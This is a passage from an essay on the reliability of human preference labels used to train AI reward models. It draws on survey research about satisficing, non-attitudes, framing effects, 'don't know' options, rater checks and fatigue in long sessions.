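These flat ratings affected the conclusions. Earlier research had found that people who value obedience in children tend to value independence less. The correlation between the two was only −0.12 in the full sample, but it reached −0.47 as Krosnick and Alwin removed more of the people with the flattest ratings. This doesn't prove that those people were careless. Someone can sincerely think that honesty, good manners and self-control are all extremely important, and removing people who rate everything alike tends to make any contrast between ratings look sharper.

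A rater who scores answers from 1 to 7 could give nearly all of them a 5. Another could judge an answer good overall and then give it the same score for accuracy, clarity and warmth. The second habit does more damage, because a reward model trained on those scores cannot learn that a warm answer may be inaccurate.

Krosnick also listed endorsing the status quo, where a person asked about changing a policy can save effort by choosing to keep things as they are. In preference labeling, the closest equivalent is accepting a label already on the screen. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, told raters that an AI had filled in the labels. Raters corrected fewer labels when they had to supply the right value as well as report the error. In an ordinary comparison, a rater might choose "about the same" to avoid deciding, although that is also the honest answer for two equally good replies.

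The last shortcut is answering at random, which Krosnick called mental coin-flipping. This would add random error to preference labels, making a clearly better response look only slightly better.

### How well the theory has held up

Roberts and colleagues reviewed 141 journal articles from 1987 to 2015 that used satisficing theory to study the quality of survey answers. For each pattern, they counted the articles with at least one significant effect in the direction the theory predicts and those with at least one in the opposite direction.

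| Pattern | Articles that studied it | Fit the theory | Contradicted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoring the first or last option | 33 | 22 | 6 |
| Agreeing with statements | 24 | 8 | 6 |
| Rating items alike | 37 | 15 | 12 |
| Choosing the middle of a scale | 25 | 9 | 2 |
| Answering at random | 2 | not counted | not counted |
| Endorsing the status quo | 1 | not counted | not counted |

Order effects have fairly good support, as do "don't know" answers (24 articles for and 8 against). Support for agreement and flat ratings is weak. Some people and cultures are more inclined to agree regardless of effort, which may explain part of the mixed record. There is almost no evidence either way for random answers or choosing the status quo.

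Of the 78 articles that examined difficulty, 58 found a significant effect of some kind, but "difficulty" often meant something other than question complexity. In 23 of the articles, it meant the difference between ways of running a survey, such as by telephone or online. Only ten compared simple judgments with complex ones, the comparison most relevant to preference labels. Journals also tend to publish positive results, so the effect probably has less support than these counts suggest. The multiplication in Krosnick's formula had weaker support. Of 64 articles that could have tested whether the factors strengthen one another, half reported any significant interaction.

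A more basic problem is that researchers rarely observe satisficing directly. They see a pattern, such as flat ratings, and infer the shortcut behind it. Roberts and colleagues note that when the pattern fails to appear, researchers usually conclude that people weren't satisficing in that survey, and seldom that the theory is wrong. This makes the theory hard to refute. People do take shortcuts, and these sometimes push answers in one direction, but claims about which shortcut a hard question will produce need much more caution.

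### How the screen changes the labels

*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) reports the best experiment on labeling. The researchers hired 917 American raters to judge whether tweets contained hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. They randomly assigned each rater to one of five screen designs, all used with the same 3,000 tweets. Three raters judged each tweet in each design, producing 44,900 judgments.

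| Screen design | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen, select all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

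Raters who saw both labels on one screen used each label less often than raters in the other designs. Weak satisficing would explain this well, since a rater could read an abusive tweet, tick one box that fits and move on without considering the other. But Kern and colleagues offer another explanation, that seeing the labels side by side leads people to exaggerate the difference between them and treat them as alternatives. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers regretted not adding a sixth design with the buttons reversed, which would at least have shown whether the order of the labels mattered.

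They then trained a separate set of models on the labels from each design, using BERT, an older language model that researchers often adapt for classifying text. The differences in accuracy were small. On test labels from all five designs, the models trained to detect offensive language with single-screen labels scored 77%, and the others scored between 79% and 80%. (This measure averages accuracy on tweets with the label and tweets without it.) For hate speech, the single-screen models scored in the middle.

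The predictions differed more than the accuracy scores suggest. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models trained on the four split designs agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90 about which tweets were offensive. The single-screen models agreed with them at only 0.68 to 0.75. So the screen layout affected how the models judged new tweets.

Nobody can tell which layout produced more accurate labels, because there are no objectively correct labels for offensiveness. Splitting the screen produced more positive labels, which is an improvement only if raters using the single screen missed real cases. Kern and colleagues found no best design and suggest using several, so that no single layout shapes the whole data set. That seems sensible for preference labeling too, particularly when raters must tick every problem they see in an answer on one screen. A rater who ticks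 "too long" may not go on to consider "factual error". But the experiment did not vary difficulty or involve training reward models, so its relevance to hard comparisons is indirect.

### Workers who passed the screening

Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, looked for shortcuts taken by individual workers. After people who submitted junk were screened out, the remaining 73 workers read short Wikipedia passages and wrote 1,225 multiple-choice questions about them, which they were told to make challenging. Writing questions leaves more evidence of how someone worked than comparing answers does, though it is a different task.

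The researchers logged time and keystrokes, and looked for signs of shortcuts, such as copying text from the passage, always typing the correct option first, or taking the answer from the opening or closing sentence. Few workers showed none of these signs. To check that the signs reflected a tendency to take shortcuts, the researchers gave workers puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Workers who fell for the wrong answers tended to show more of the signs.

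The shortcuts made the questions worse. Models given only part of the material, such as the options without the passage, did better on questions from shortcut-prone workers. Malaviya and colleagues also trained models on questions from the third of workers who scored highest on a combined measure of shortcuts, and tested them on everyone else's questions. These models scored 83.4%, against 86.9% for models trained on the same number of questions from randomly chosen workers. Part of that gap may come from the test, since leaving out the shortcut-prone workers' questions probably made it harder.

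The study does not support the claim about difficulty. Workers were hardly more likely to take shortcuts on longer passages, or on passages that mentioned fewer people and places, which the researchers expected to be harder to write about (correlations ranged from −0.09 to 0.16). But no passage was longer than 250 words, and length is a crude measure of difficulty, so this is weak evidence against the theory.

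The time workers spent and the amount they typed were also only weakly related to how easily the partial-information models could answer their questions. Copying and the position of the correct option were better indicators.

### Checking raters and paying them

A *trap question* hides an instruction in the text, such as "choose the second option to show you have read this". Roberts and colleagues report that trap questions help find inattentive respondents, that removing those people can make estimates more reliable, and that the traps may make others pay more attention afterward. Only six of the 141 articles used them. Trap questions test reading, the easiest part of a rater's job. Removing people can also change whose values the model learns. For example, if less educated raters fail more often, a stricter check leaves a more educated group.

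Items with known answers test raters' judgment as well as their reading, but most preference comparisons have no known answer, so developers can use pairs in which one response is obviously worse. A rater who clicks at random will fail about half of these, but one who works properly on easy pairs and gives up on hard ones will pass them all.

Companies often have an expert recheck some of each rater's labels instead. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, worked out how well this can succeed. In their model, a rater treats a share η of the items carefully and flips a coin on the rest. If a careful rater would choose answer A with probability p, and the expert would with probability q, then

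P(rater and expert agree) = 1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2).

On close comparisons, even a perfectly careful rater will often disagree with the expert, so carelessness barely shows. Liu and colleagues therefore propose giving raters some items twice. If a careful rater contradicts themselves with probability δ/2, the chance that the two labels match is 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2. This doesn't depend on whether the rater shares the expert's taste. The formulas give these rates of agreement for a rater who is careful on every item and one who is careful on 80%:

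| Check | Careful on every item | Careful on 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, close comparisons (p = q = 0.6) | 52.0% | 51.6% |
| Expert, clear comparisons (p = q = 0.95) | 90.5% | 82.4% |
| Repeated items, careful raters match themselves 90% of the time | 90.0% | 82.0% |
| Repeated items, careful raters match themselves 68% of the time | 68.0% | 64.4% |

On three of the four preference data sets that Liu and colleagues examined, an expert would have to check roughly 100 to 500 labels per rater to detect carelessness reliably. For a rater who produces 1,000 labels a week, that is roughly 10 to 50 percent of a week's work, and the company might as well hire the expert to do the labeling. Detecting carelessness with repeated items usually took fewer checks.

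The bottom row of the table shows that repeated items are a weaker check on hard questions. The 68% figure comes from the repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. If careful people are that inconsistent, the gap between a careful rater and a careless one shrinks from 8 points to less than 4. A company using this check could penalize raters for being given difficult work. Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming δ is the same for every item.

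They also studied how to pay raters when the company can't observe effort and can reward only the quality it measures by checking their work. One scheme pays a bonus to anyone who passes a threshold, and another raises pay steadily with measured quality. Under both, the company does worse than it could if it saw effort perfectly, but the shortfall shrinks as it checks more items. With steadily rising pay, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of items checked, so doubling the checks halves it. With the threshold bonus, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 100 checks to 200 removes only about a third of it.

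This is a mathematical result, not an experiment in which raters earned different amounts. The survey evidence is also thin, since only four of the articles Roberts and colleagues reviewed looked at incentives. Whether money helps probably depends on whether people choose their shortcuts. Krosnick described satisficing as close to a decision to use less energy, which better pay could change. But Roberts and colleagues point out that many mental shortcuts are automatic, and a bonus may do little to prevent a shortcut the rater doesn't notice.

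Some survey software warns people who answer faster than they could have read the question. This should stop the most blatant careless clicking, and it takes almost no effort to add. But a warning can only make people take longer, and *Cascading Biases* found that time was a poor indicator of quality. A rater can wait ten seconds and then click the same button. Skilled raters may also be fast, so a fixed time limit would trigger needless warnings for some of the best ones.

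### Shortcuts that look like careful work

Most of these checks look for missing effort or random answers, so they are best at catching strong satisficing. Weak satisficing is harder to catch because the rater still reads, thinks and decides.

Suppose a rater spends three minutes on the dying-father comparison and reads every line of both answers. They vote for B because it is more detailed, without looking up its medical claim. The claim is wrong, so their label rewards an answer with a medical error. The label still passes every check, because the rater took enough time to seem diligent, passes trap questions, chooses correctly on easy pairs and would probably vote for B again next week.

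Repeated items can even favor such raters. Someone who always picks the longer answer will match their earlier choices 100% of the time, compared with 90% for the careful rater in the table. If pay rises with consistency, the person who picks by length earns more for less work. The model Liu and colleagues use can't represent this person, because it assumes that a rater who isn't careful chooses at random. Swapping the two answers on the second showing would expose someone who always chooses the one on the left, but not someone who always chooses the longer one.

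A check can catch this kind of shortcut only if the shortcut and careful judgment lead to different answers. A developer could take a good answer, plant an error in it, make it longer and more confident, and see whether raters still prefer it to the original. The error would have to be about as hard to find as those in ordinary work, or the test would measure attention again. Raters might also miss the error because they lack the knowledge to spot it. Giving half of them a reliable reference would help distinguish these raters from those who took the shortcut, since a rater who has the facts and still misses the error probably didn't look for it.

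## Opinions formed on the spot, and the effect of wording

A rater can read both answers in full, check the medical facts and think hard, and still have no settled preference to report. Survey researchers distinguish between *non-attitudes*, which are answers from people who have no opinion on the matter, and *constructed preferences*, which people form while answering, based on whatever the question draws their attention to.

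Suppose four raters all choose the gentle Answer A in the case of the dying father. A hospice nurse who has believed in gentleness for twenty years has a stable opinion, and would choose A however the user worded the request. A student who has never considered the matter thinks about it carefully and is moved by the word "dying". The student's choice is a constructed preference, and might have been the frank Answer B if the user had written about "hiding the truth" from the father. A programmer has a non-attitude, meaning no view before or after reading the question, and clicks A because the screen requires a choice. A lawyer has firm views about honesty but carelessly clicks A without reading. Better pay might persuade the lawyer to read the answers, but it probably wouldn't make the student's choice depend less on wording, because the student already thought carefully.

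In *Nonattitudes*, a review of the survey evidence, Smith (1981) pointed out that researchers had applied the term "nonattitude" both to people who don't know what a question refers to and to people who understand it and give an honest, spontaneous opinion. Smith thought answers fall along a continuum from no attitude to a firm one.

### The same people, two years apart

The idea of non-attitudes comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who in 1964 examined a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about thirteen people in twenty took the same side as they had two years earlier, compared with the ten in twenty expected from coin flips. Real changes of mind are a poor explanation because the overall split barely moved, so people switching in one direction would have had to balance those switching in the other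 almost exactly. Smith adds that answers four years apart typically matched about as well as answers two years apart, which is hard to explain if people were gradually changing their views.

Converse proposed that some people held fixed opinions and everyone else answered at random. If 30% have fixed opinions and 70% choose between two sides at random, 65% will take the same side twice. Converse tested this on people who switched sides between 1956 and 1958. If they were guessing, their 1958 answers should not predict their 1960 answers. The results matched the model almost exactly for a question about the government's role in power and housing, and closely for the others.

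Critics blamed the questions. Pierce and Rose (1974), in *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, rejected the claim that only 20 to 30 percent of Americans had true attitudes, and argued that a person's answers can vary around a true attitude. Christopher Achen reanalyzed the data a year later and also attributed most of the error to the questions. This explanation also fits the 65% match rate. If everyone has a real opinion but vague wording leads each person to pick the wrong side 23% of the time, 65% will still give matching answers.

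In this simple form, Converse's test cannot distinguish between the two accounts. Under both, people who have switched sides once have an even chance of switching again, and people who have given the same answer twice have a 73% chance of giving it a third time. The difference matters to a developer because most labels on such questions contain no information if Converse was right, whereas if the critics were right, every label contains some, and averaging enough of them recovers what people think.

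### Opinions about laws that didn't exist

Some researchers have tested for non-attitudes by asking about fictitious or obscure topics. In a study reported in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people around Cincinnati whether to repeal the nonexistent "1975 Public Affairs Act", and about a third gave an opinion. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked about real bills that most people wouldn't have heard of. Roughly 30% gave an opinion when the question didn't mention "don't know", and about 10% when it did.

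People also have opinions on familiar subjects that they know little about. Smith cites a Gallup poll in which 96% of Americans had an opinion on the importance of a balanced budget. A third didn't know that the budget was unbalanced, and only 3% knew roughly how big the deficit was. (This isn't absurd, since a person can value balanced budgets without knowing this year's figure.)

People asked about invented laws may answer from a general attitude rather than at random. Someone who distrusts the government may be happy to repeal any act, so their answer is good evidence only of their trust in government. Similarly, a rater comparing two explanations of an obscure tax rule could choose the one that fits their general view of taxes, and the developer would record that choice as a judgment of the explanations.

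Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, a review of the field, suggests that people without an opinion may give an arbitrary one to avoid looking uninformed if the wording implies that they should have one. A labeling screen that requires an answer before the rater can continue applies more pressure than most interviewers do.

### Two wordings of one question

A *framing effect* is a change in answers caused by rewording a question without changing its substance. In a study that Donald Rugg published in 1941, some Americans were asked whether the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy, and others were asked whether it should allow them. Among those who gave an opinion, 54% would forbid the speeches, but 75% would not allow them. Forbidding something and not allowing it are logically the same, but "forbid" sounds harsher.

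The most famous example is the disease problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. Students read that a disease would kill 600 people unless the authorities acted, and chose between two programs. One group read these descriptions:

- Program A will save 200 people.
- Program B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody.

The other group read about the same programs in terms of deaths. Under the first program, 400 people will die. Under the second, there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will. In the group that read about lives saved, 72% chose the certain outcome, compared with 22% in the group that read about deaths.

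Neither program is the right answer, but no fixed preference between them can explain both results. David Mandel (2014) objected that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would give the two descriptions different meanings. When he wrote "exactly 200", the effect disappeared. Ordinary wording can still distort labels, because raters will read it in ordinary ways. But Mandel's result shows how hard it is to write two versions of a question that mean exactly the same thing.

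### Why value questions are exposed

People can often recall a fact when asked for it, but to answer a question about values they usually have to weigh several considerations, none of them decisive. John Zaller argued in 1992 that people hold a mix of considerations on political topics and answer from whichever ones come to mind. Suppose the student has six thoughts about telling the father, four favoring gentleness and two favoring frankness. If one comes to mind at random, the student chooses A 67% of the time. If three come to mind and the student follows the majority, that rises to 80%. Thinking longer makes the choice more consistent, and wording that brings the thoughts about frankness to mind first makes B more likely.

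Moral content alone doesn't make answers unstable. Among the policy questions Converse studied, the one on school desegregation drew some of the most stable answers, while the one on power and housing, which few people had ever thought about, drew the least stable. Smith's review lists closeness to everyday life and a clear, concrete question among the conditions for consistent answers. Much AI feedback meets neither condition. Few raters have long held a view on how a chatbot should discuss abortion, though many have firm views on abortion itself.

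Firm opinions may offer less protection than this suggests. Krosnick reports that, surprisingly, the order of options affected people who were certain of their opinions as much as people who weren't. The tendency to agree with any statement was also equally strong in both groups.

### The reactor requests and the greeting

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues looked for these problems in two existing data sets of human feedback in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. In PluriHarms, 100 raters scored requests to an AI system from 0 (harmless) to 100. In PRISM, people talked with AI models and scored the replies on a similar scale.

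PluriHarms contains no repeated requests, so the researchers used software that measures similarity of meaning to find seven pairs of similar requests, three of which they judged equivalent. For those three pairs, raters gave scores within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time.

| Subject of the paired requests | Average harm score, first wording | Average harm score, second wording | Raters more than 30 points apart |
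|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

The app and reactor requests produced similar shares of large swings. The swings nearly canceled out in the app pair, as random error does, but leaned downward in the reactor pair, where the average score fell by 15 points. One rater scored the two reactor requests 100 and 0. The first version mentioned ignoring alarms and the second mentioned suppressing automatic shutdown. An engineer would find these about equally worrying, but other people might not.

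This is suggestive evidence of a framing effect, though it comes from only three pairs, and one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. Someone could reasonably read one reactor request as an attempt to cause an accident and the other as an attempt to get more power. The study also had no comparison group of raters who scored the same wording twice, so we can't tell how many of the individual swings would have happened without a change in wording.

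Each of the other four pairs matched a request with a worse one, such as a mild description of children tormenting a cat with a graphic one. Raters scored the worse request at least 15 points lower in 8% of cases. One rater gave the mild version 100 and the graphic version 6. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret these reversals as non-attitudes but acknowledge that confusion about the scale could also explain them.

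PRISM does contain repeats. The researchers found 44 cases where a rater had scored the same reply to the same request, from the same model, at least 15 points apart. One rater gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?", in reply to "Hello", scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers sorted the 44 cases by hand:

- They called 25 cases non-attitudes, because they could see no reason to prefer one score to another.
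- They called 14 constructed preferences. One rater scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, and the reply could seem either balanced or evasive.
- They attributed four to confusion or inattention, such as a score of 91 for a reply that only repeated the user's words.
- They judged one to be a real but unsettled opinion, about whether an AI should agree with a political statement.

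Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 cases involving greetings and other pleasantries as non-attitudes, but none of the 18 involving subjective questions, values or writing tasks. They take this as support for their categories. But the pattern partly results from how they assigned those categories, since they considered whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content. And because they examined only inconsistent scores, the 57% is a share of those 44 cases, not an estimate of how common non-attitudes are in human feedback.

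Some of the 44 cases may not be separate occasions. After the opening message, PRISM participants saw two replies at a time from the same model, which could be identical. One example is a question about changing the topic during a conversation about slavery, and a rater is unlikely to have had that exchange twice in the same words. Four of the nine PRISM examples in the paper also include a score of exactly 50, which could mean that a rater left a slider in the middle.

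The greeting is also a poor example of the effect of complexity, because few questions are easier. It matters little if raters score pleasantries at random. The Kanye West reply is closer to the cases that matter, where a rater has to weigh considerations and the rating depends on which ones come to mind.

### How common is inconsistency?

The paper's broader claim is that raters are routinely inconsistent, scoring very similar items at least 15 points apart. The typical rater did this for 37% of similar pairs in PluriHarms and 56% in PRISM.

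The PRISM figure is probably weak evidence about stability. A participant's opening message went to up to four models, and the participant scored each reply. Four replies form six pairs, and raters are supposed to give different replies different scores. PRISM's roughly 8,000 conversations could produce up to 48,000 such pairs. A check in the paper's appendix classes 55% of 43,933 pairs as inconsistent, close to the typical rater's 56%. The main analysis uses only 683 pairs, of which 136 (20%) were inconsistent, and more than half of those 136 also involved different replies.

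A rater's scores can also change while their preferences stay the same. A rater who gives a reply 87 one day and 54 another may have thought it the best available both times. Training that uses only which answer won would be unaffected in that case. Neither data set provides a clean estimate of how often raters would reverse a comparison.

### Does filtering remove noise or people?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistent raters judge harm more leniently, and that removing them changes the results. They give two headline figures, a 13-point shift in average harm scores and a reversal of the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. These figures depend on a different measure of inconsistency, which doesn't use repeats or similar pairs. For each rater and each theme, such as privacy or child harm, it is

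variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected from random sets of that rater's scores.

A low ratio means that a rater treats requests on the same theme alike. Suppose Ana and Ben rate the harm of five requests about computer security, ranging from choosing a password to breaking into a bank. Ana gives every request 90, while Ben gives 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. If each rater's random sets have a variance of 1,000, Ana's ratio is 0 and Ben's is 800/1,000 = 0.8. Ben counts as the inconsistent one, although he told the requests apart and Ana reacted only to the topic. Ben's average is also lower, at 60 against 90. The correlation between "inconsistency" and leniency was strong in the data (−0.65 between the ratio and the average harm score), but such a correlation could arise in this way even if no rater was unreliable.

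The 13.2-point gap is between the more and less consistent halves of the raters. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half that, 6.6 points.

The 18.6% figure comes from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters for each request and took the majority verdict, counting scores above 50 as harmful. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests in PluriHarms, or about 11%. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the published figure may combine both changes, although the paper presents it as the effect of removing inconsistent raters. Removing half the raters at random would also change some verdicts, particularly on requests that score near 50, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

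Removing these raters would give more weight to people who see more harm, and the study does not show that those people are more accurate. Removing them might still reduce noise, but Ghafouri and colleagues did not compare reward models trained with and without this filter, and they call its effect on reward models an open question.

Their own analysis gives another reason not to filter by person. Differences between themes accounted for about half of the variation in the ratio that the measured demographic and psychological traits left unexplained, while differences between raters accounted for only about 11%. This suggests that developers should look for problematic topics before they look for problematic raters. A filter by person would probably not exclude a particular demographic group, though, because the measured traits explained almost none of the variation.

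Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain raters' inconsistencies, because these remain among people who pass attention checks and depend on content and wording. They also argue that a better statistical model wouldn't be enough to handle the noise, because developers should discard non-attitudes but can learn something from constructed preferences. They accept that a rater who would choose A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that may be worth training on. They also concede that nobody knows how common these problems are across human feedback, or how much they affect finished models.

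The paper's reply about statistical models is its strongest. No formula can recover the programmer's opinion about the dying father, because the programmer doesn't have one. But developers can apply different treatments only if they know which case they have, and the paper offers little evidence that anyone can tell.

### What a second answer reveals

The repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* are a more direct test of stability. Raters preferred the same answer in 51 of 75, or 68%. Suppose a rater has a usual choice on every pair and makes it with probability p, that p is the same for all pairs, and that errors on the two occasions are independent. The choices match if the rater makes the usual choice both times or departs from it both times:

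p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68.

This simplifies to p² − p + 0.16 = 0, which gives p = 0.8, so one label in five would go against the rater's usual choice. The student who goes with the majority of three thoughts would be just as consistent.

The estimate is rough. The 68% has a standard error of √(0.68 × 0.32 / 75), or about 5.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 79% and a range for p of 0.69 to 0.88. The real uncertainty is greater because the 75 comparisons came from only ten of the study's 87 participants. Agreement was 74% for choices that raters had first called "much better" and 59% for those they had called "slightly better", but with so few comparisons this gap could be chance. Raters could also answer "about the same", so some of the 24 mismatches may be ties instead of reversals.

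The same 68% would also result if raters had a fixed preference on 36% of pairs and flipped a coin on the other 64%, as in Converse's account. A third round wouldn't help to rule this out, because all three answers would match 52% of the time under either explanation. With four rounds, all the answers would match 41% of the time under the earlier explanation and 44% under Converse's, and it would take over two thousand pairs to tell the two apart.

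Asking raters the same question again does not reveal mistakes they make every time, and it can fail to reveal less regular ones too. If p is now the chance of choosing the *better* answer, the equation has a second solution, p = 0.2. Raters who choose the worse answer 80% of the time are therefore as consistent as raters who choose the better one that often. For example, if raters without medical training choose Answer B 80% of the time because they miss its error, a retest will show 68% agreement without revealing the mistake.

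Framing effects can persist in a retest for the same reason. If everyone in Rugg's survey had been asked the same wording a week later and repeated their original answers, the gap between "forbid" and "not allow" would have remained.

### The dispute over "don't know"

The obvious remedy for non-attitudes is to let people say that they have no opinion. Smith reports that offering an explicit "don't know" option typically raises the share of people who give that answer by 20 to 25 percentage points. In the 1978 General Social Survey, 5% of people declined to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative when the question didn't mention that option, and 22% declined when it did. People who choose the option tend to know and care less about the topic, as one would expect of people who lack opinions.

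Krosnick came to doubt that offering a "don't know" option improves the data. If the option removed meaningless answers, the remaining answers should be more reliable and more closely related to people's other answers, but generally they are not. When interviewers press people who said they had no opinion, those people give answers that help predict what they think and do. People choose "don't know" for many reasons besides having no opinion, including mixed feelings, a confusing question and a belief that only experts may have a view. It is also an easy way to avoid the work of answering, and people choose it more often toward the end of a questionnaire.

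Nine experiments in three large household surveys, published by Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues in 2002, support this view. People with less education and people who put little effort into answering were more likely to choose a no-opinion option, and more people chose one later in the survey. Leaving the options out did not make answers less consistent over time.

The experiments are good evidence against offering the option routinely, but they don't refute the results on obscure laws, where offering it removed about two-thirds of the opinions. The results probably differ because of how much respondents know. Most know something relevant to an ordinary political question, so pressing them yields a real if tentative view, but it doesn't when they have never heard of the act they are asked about. By this reasoning, a rater who finds the father's case agonizing should have to choose, while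 a rater who can't read the programming language in both answers should be able to decline.

Labeling studies suggest that few raters would abuse a "don't know" option. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment that offered it to half the raters. Fewer than 3% chose it, and the overall distribution of labels did not change. In another study they cite, raters said they were uncertain more often about some kinds of text, and a model trained on the data also performed poorly on those kinds. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) compared raters from five countries. About 5% of labels were "I don't know", and these were more common on posts that raters from the same country disagreed about.

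So the option can help to locate hard items. It is less clear why raters rarely choose it. They may nearly always have an opinion about hate speech, a familiar subject, or paid raters may worry that admitting ignorance will count against them. The researchers in the five-country study suspected that their American raters, whom the labeling platform had certified as highly experienced, held back from using it. None of these studies offered the option on comparisons of long or technical answers, where raters would have the most reason to use it.

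### Ties, skips and second wordings

A tie means the rater judged two answers equally good, and a skip means the rater couldn't judge them. Many labeling screens offer a tie option but no skip option, or offer neither. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 148 of 821 judgments (18%) were "about the same", and the data don't show how many of these came from raters who couldn't decide.

The difference matters in training. One common method counts a tie as half a win for each answer, so that the penalty is

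−½ log σ(Δ) − ½ log σ(−Δ),

where Δ is the gap between the two rewards and σ is the logistic function. The penalty is smallest when Δ = 0, so every tie pulls the two rewards together. That is right for two equally good replies. If one answer contains an error that the rater couldn't assess, the reward model will learn that the error doesn't matter. A skip should add no penalty at all.

The middle option on a rating scale also confuses people. In a pilot survey for *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation* (2026), participants judging replies to hateful and misleading claims couldn't tell whether "neither agree nor disagree" meant that a reply was partly effective or that the question didn't apply.

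Developers should therefore offer both options under plain labels, such as "equally good" and "I don't know enough to judge". Skips are less of a problem for developers than for pollsters, because developers can send the item to somebody better qualified. But if developers simply drop skipped items, the reward model will have the least data on the hardest questions. This design is untested on difficult comparisons, and raters who want to save effort might skip too often.

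Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, and estimate that 500 repeats would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They also suggest that 15 to 20 repeats are enough to estimate one person's consistency, but this is too optimistic. If a rater's true rate of agreement with their own earlier answers is 68%, an estimate from 20 repeats will often be anywhere from 48% to 88%. Pooling all 500 repeats narrows the range to about 4 points either side of the true rate, so repeats are better for finding unreliable kinds of question than for deciding which raters to dismiss.

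Rewording a question can reveal wording effects that repeating it would miss. Ghafouri and colleagues propose writing a second version of 10 to 15% of items and giving the two versions to different raters, which requires no extra labels. If the groups are large and randomly assigned, a difference between their averages must come from the wording. Keeping the substance the same is hard, though. The paper's examples treat "harmful" and "dangerous" as equivalent, but an insulting reply can be harmful without being dangerous.

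A framing effect doesn't show which wording is right, and a developer who mixes "forbid" and "not allow" gets an average that depends on the proportion of each. But mixing them prevents one arbitrary phrase from shaping every label, and large differences between the answers show where raters' preferences depend on the wording. For those items, it would make sense to ask separately about the considerations that the wordings bring to mind, such as kindness and honesty in the father's case, before asking for an overall choice.

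## Fatigue and order in long sessions

A rater could make any of the mistakes described so far on the first comparison of the day. Most raters then judge dozens or hundreds more, and their later judgments can differ from their earlier ones.

*Fatigue* is a loss of effort or attention as the work goes on. *Practice* is an improvement in skill or speed. *Drift* is a gradual change in a rater's standard, such as how harsh a reply has to be before it counts as harmful, and it can happen even while the rater stays alert.

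Raters' judgments can also depend on what they read just before. In a *contrast effect*, an item seems less like the one before it. The frank Answer B in the case of the dying father may seem gentle to a rater who has just read something brutal. In an *assimilation effect*, an item seems more like the one before it. Eckman and colleagues illustrate contrast with a very tall person, who makes others look shorter, and assimilation with an unethical politician, who can make other politicians seem less ethical.

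### Why a rate might fall

If raters mark 30% of posts as harmful in their first hour and 20% in their third, the drop could have several causes. Tired raters may be missing veiled threats. Practiced raters may have learned to recognize jokes they used to flag. Reading abuse for hours may have raised their threshold for what counts as harmful. Contrast could lower the rate if raters compare each post with the worst one they remember, which may be more extreme by the third hour. Assimilation could lower it if the later posts happened to be milder, since each would make the next seem milder. Finally, raters may be flagging fewer posts because they have learned that marking one as harmful brings up more questions.

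A developer could distinguish these explanations by shuffling the posts separately for each rater and planting test posts with clear answers throughout the session. A random half of the raters would get a long break in the middle. For some posts, the developer would also randomize whether a severe or a mild post came just before, and whether a "harmful" label led to more questions.

| Explanation | Mistakes on test posts late in the session | What should bring the rate back up |
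|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | More | A break |
| Practice | Fewer | Nothing |
| Drift | About the same | Reviewing the original examples |
| Contrast or assimilation | Depends on the post before | Different neighbors |
| Avoiding extra questions | More harmful posts missed | Removing the extra questions |

This works best for posts that are plainly harmful or harmless. On borderline posts, improvement from practice can look identical to drift, because nobody can say whether the rater's new standard is better than the old one.

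### Longer surveys and later questions

In a 2009 experiment, Galešić and Bošnjak told people that a web survey would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They randomized the order of the question blocks, so later questions were not systematically harder or duller. People answered later questions faster, wrote shorter replies to open questions, and varied their answers less when several items shared a grid. Summarizing the study, Revilla and Hoehne (2020) add that people skipped more questions near the end.

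Faster answers alone could reflect practice, but answers that are also shorter and more uniform look more like fatigue. The stated length also affected whether people took part. In *Surely Shorter is Better* (Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues, 2025), 75% of people started the 10-minute version, 65% the 20-minute and 62% the 30-minute.

Roberts and Eva, in *Data Quality in telephone surveys and the effect of questionnaire length*, also found lower-quality answers later in the interview. Their experiment used interviews of about 30, 45 or 60 minutes in Germany, Hungary, Poland and Switzerland.

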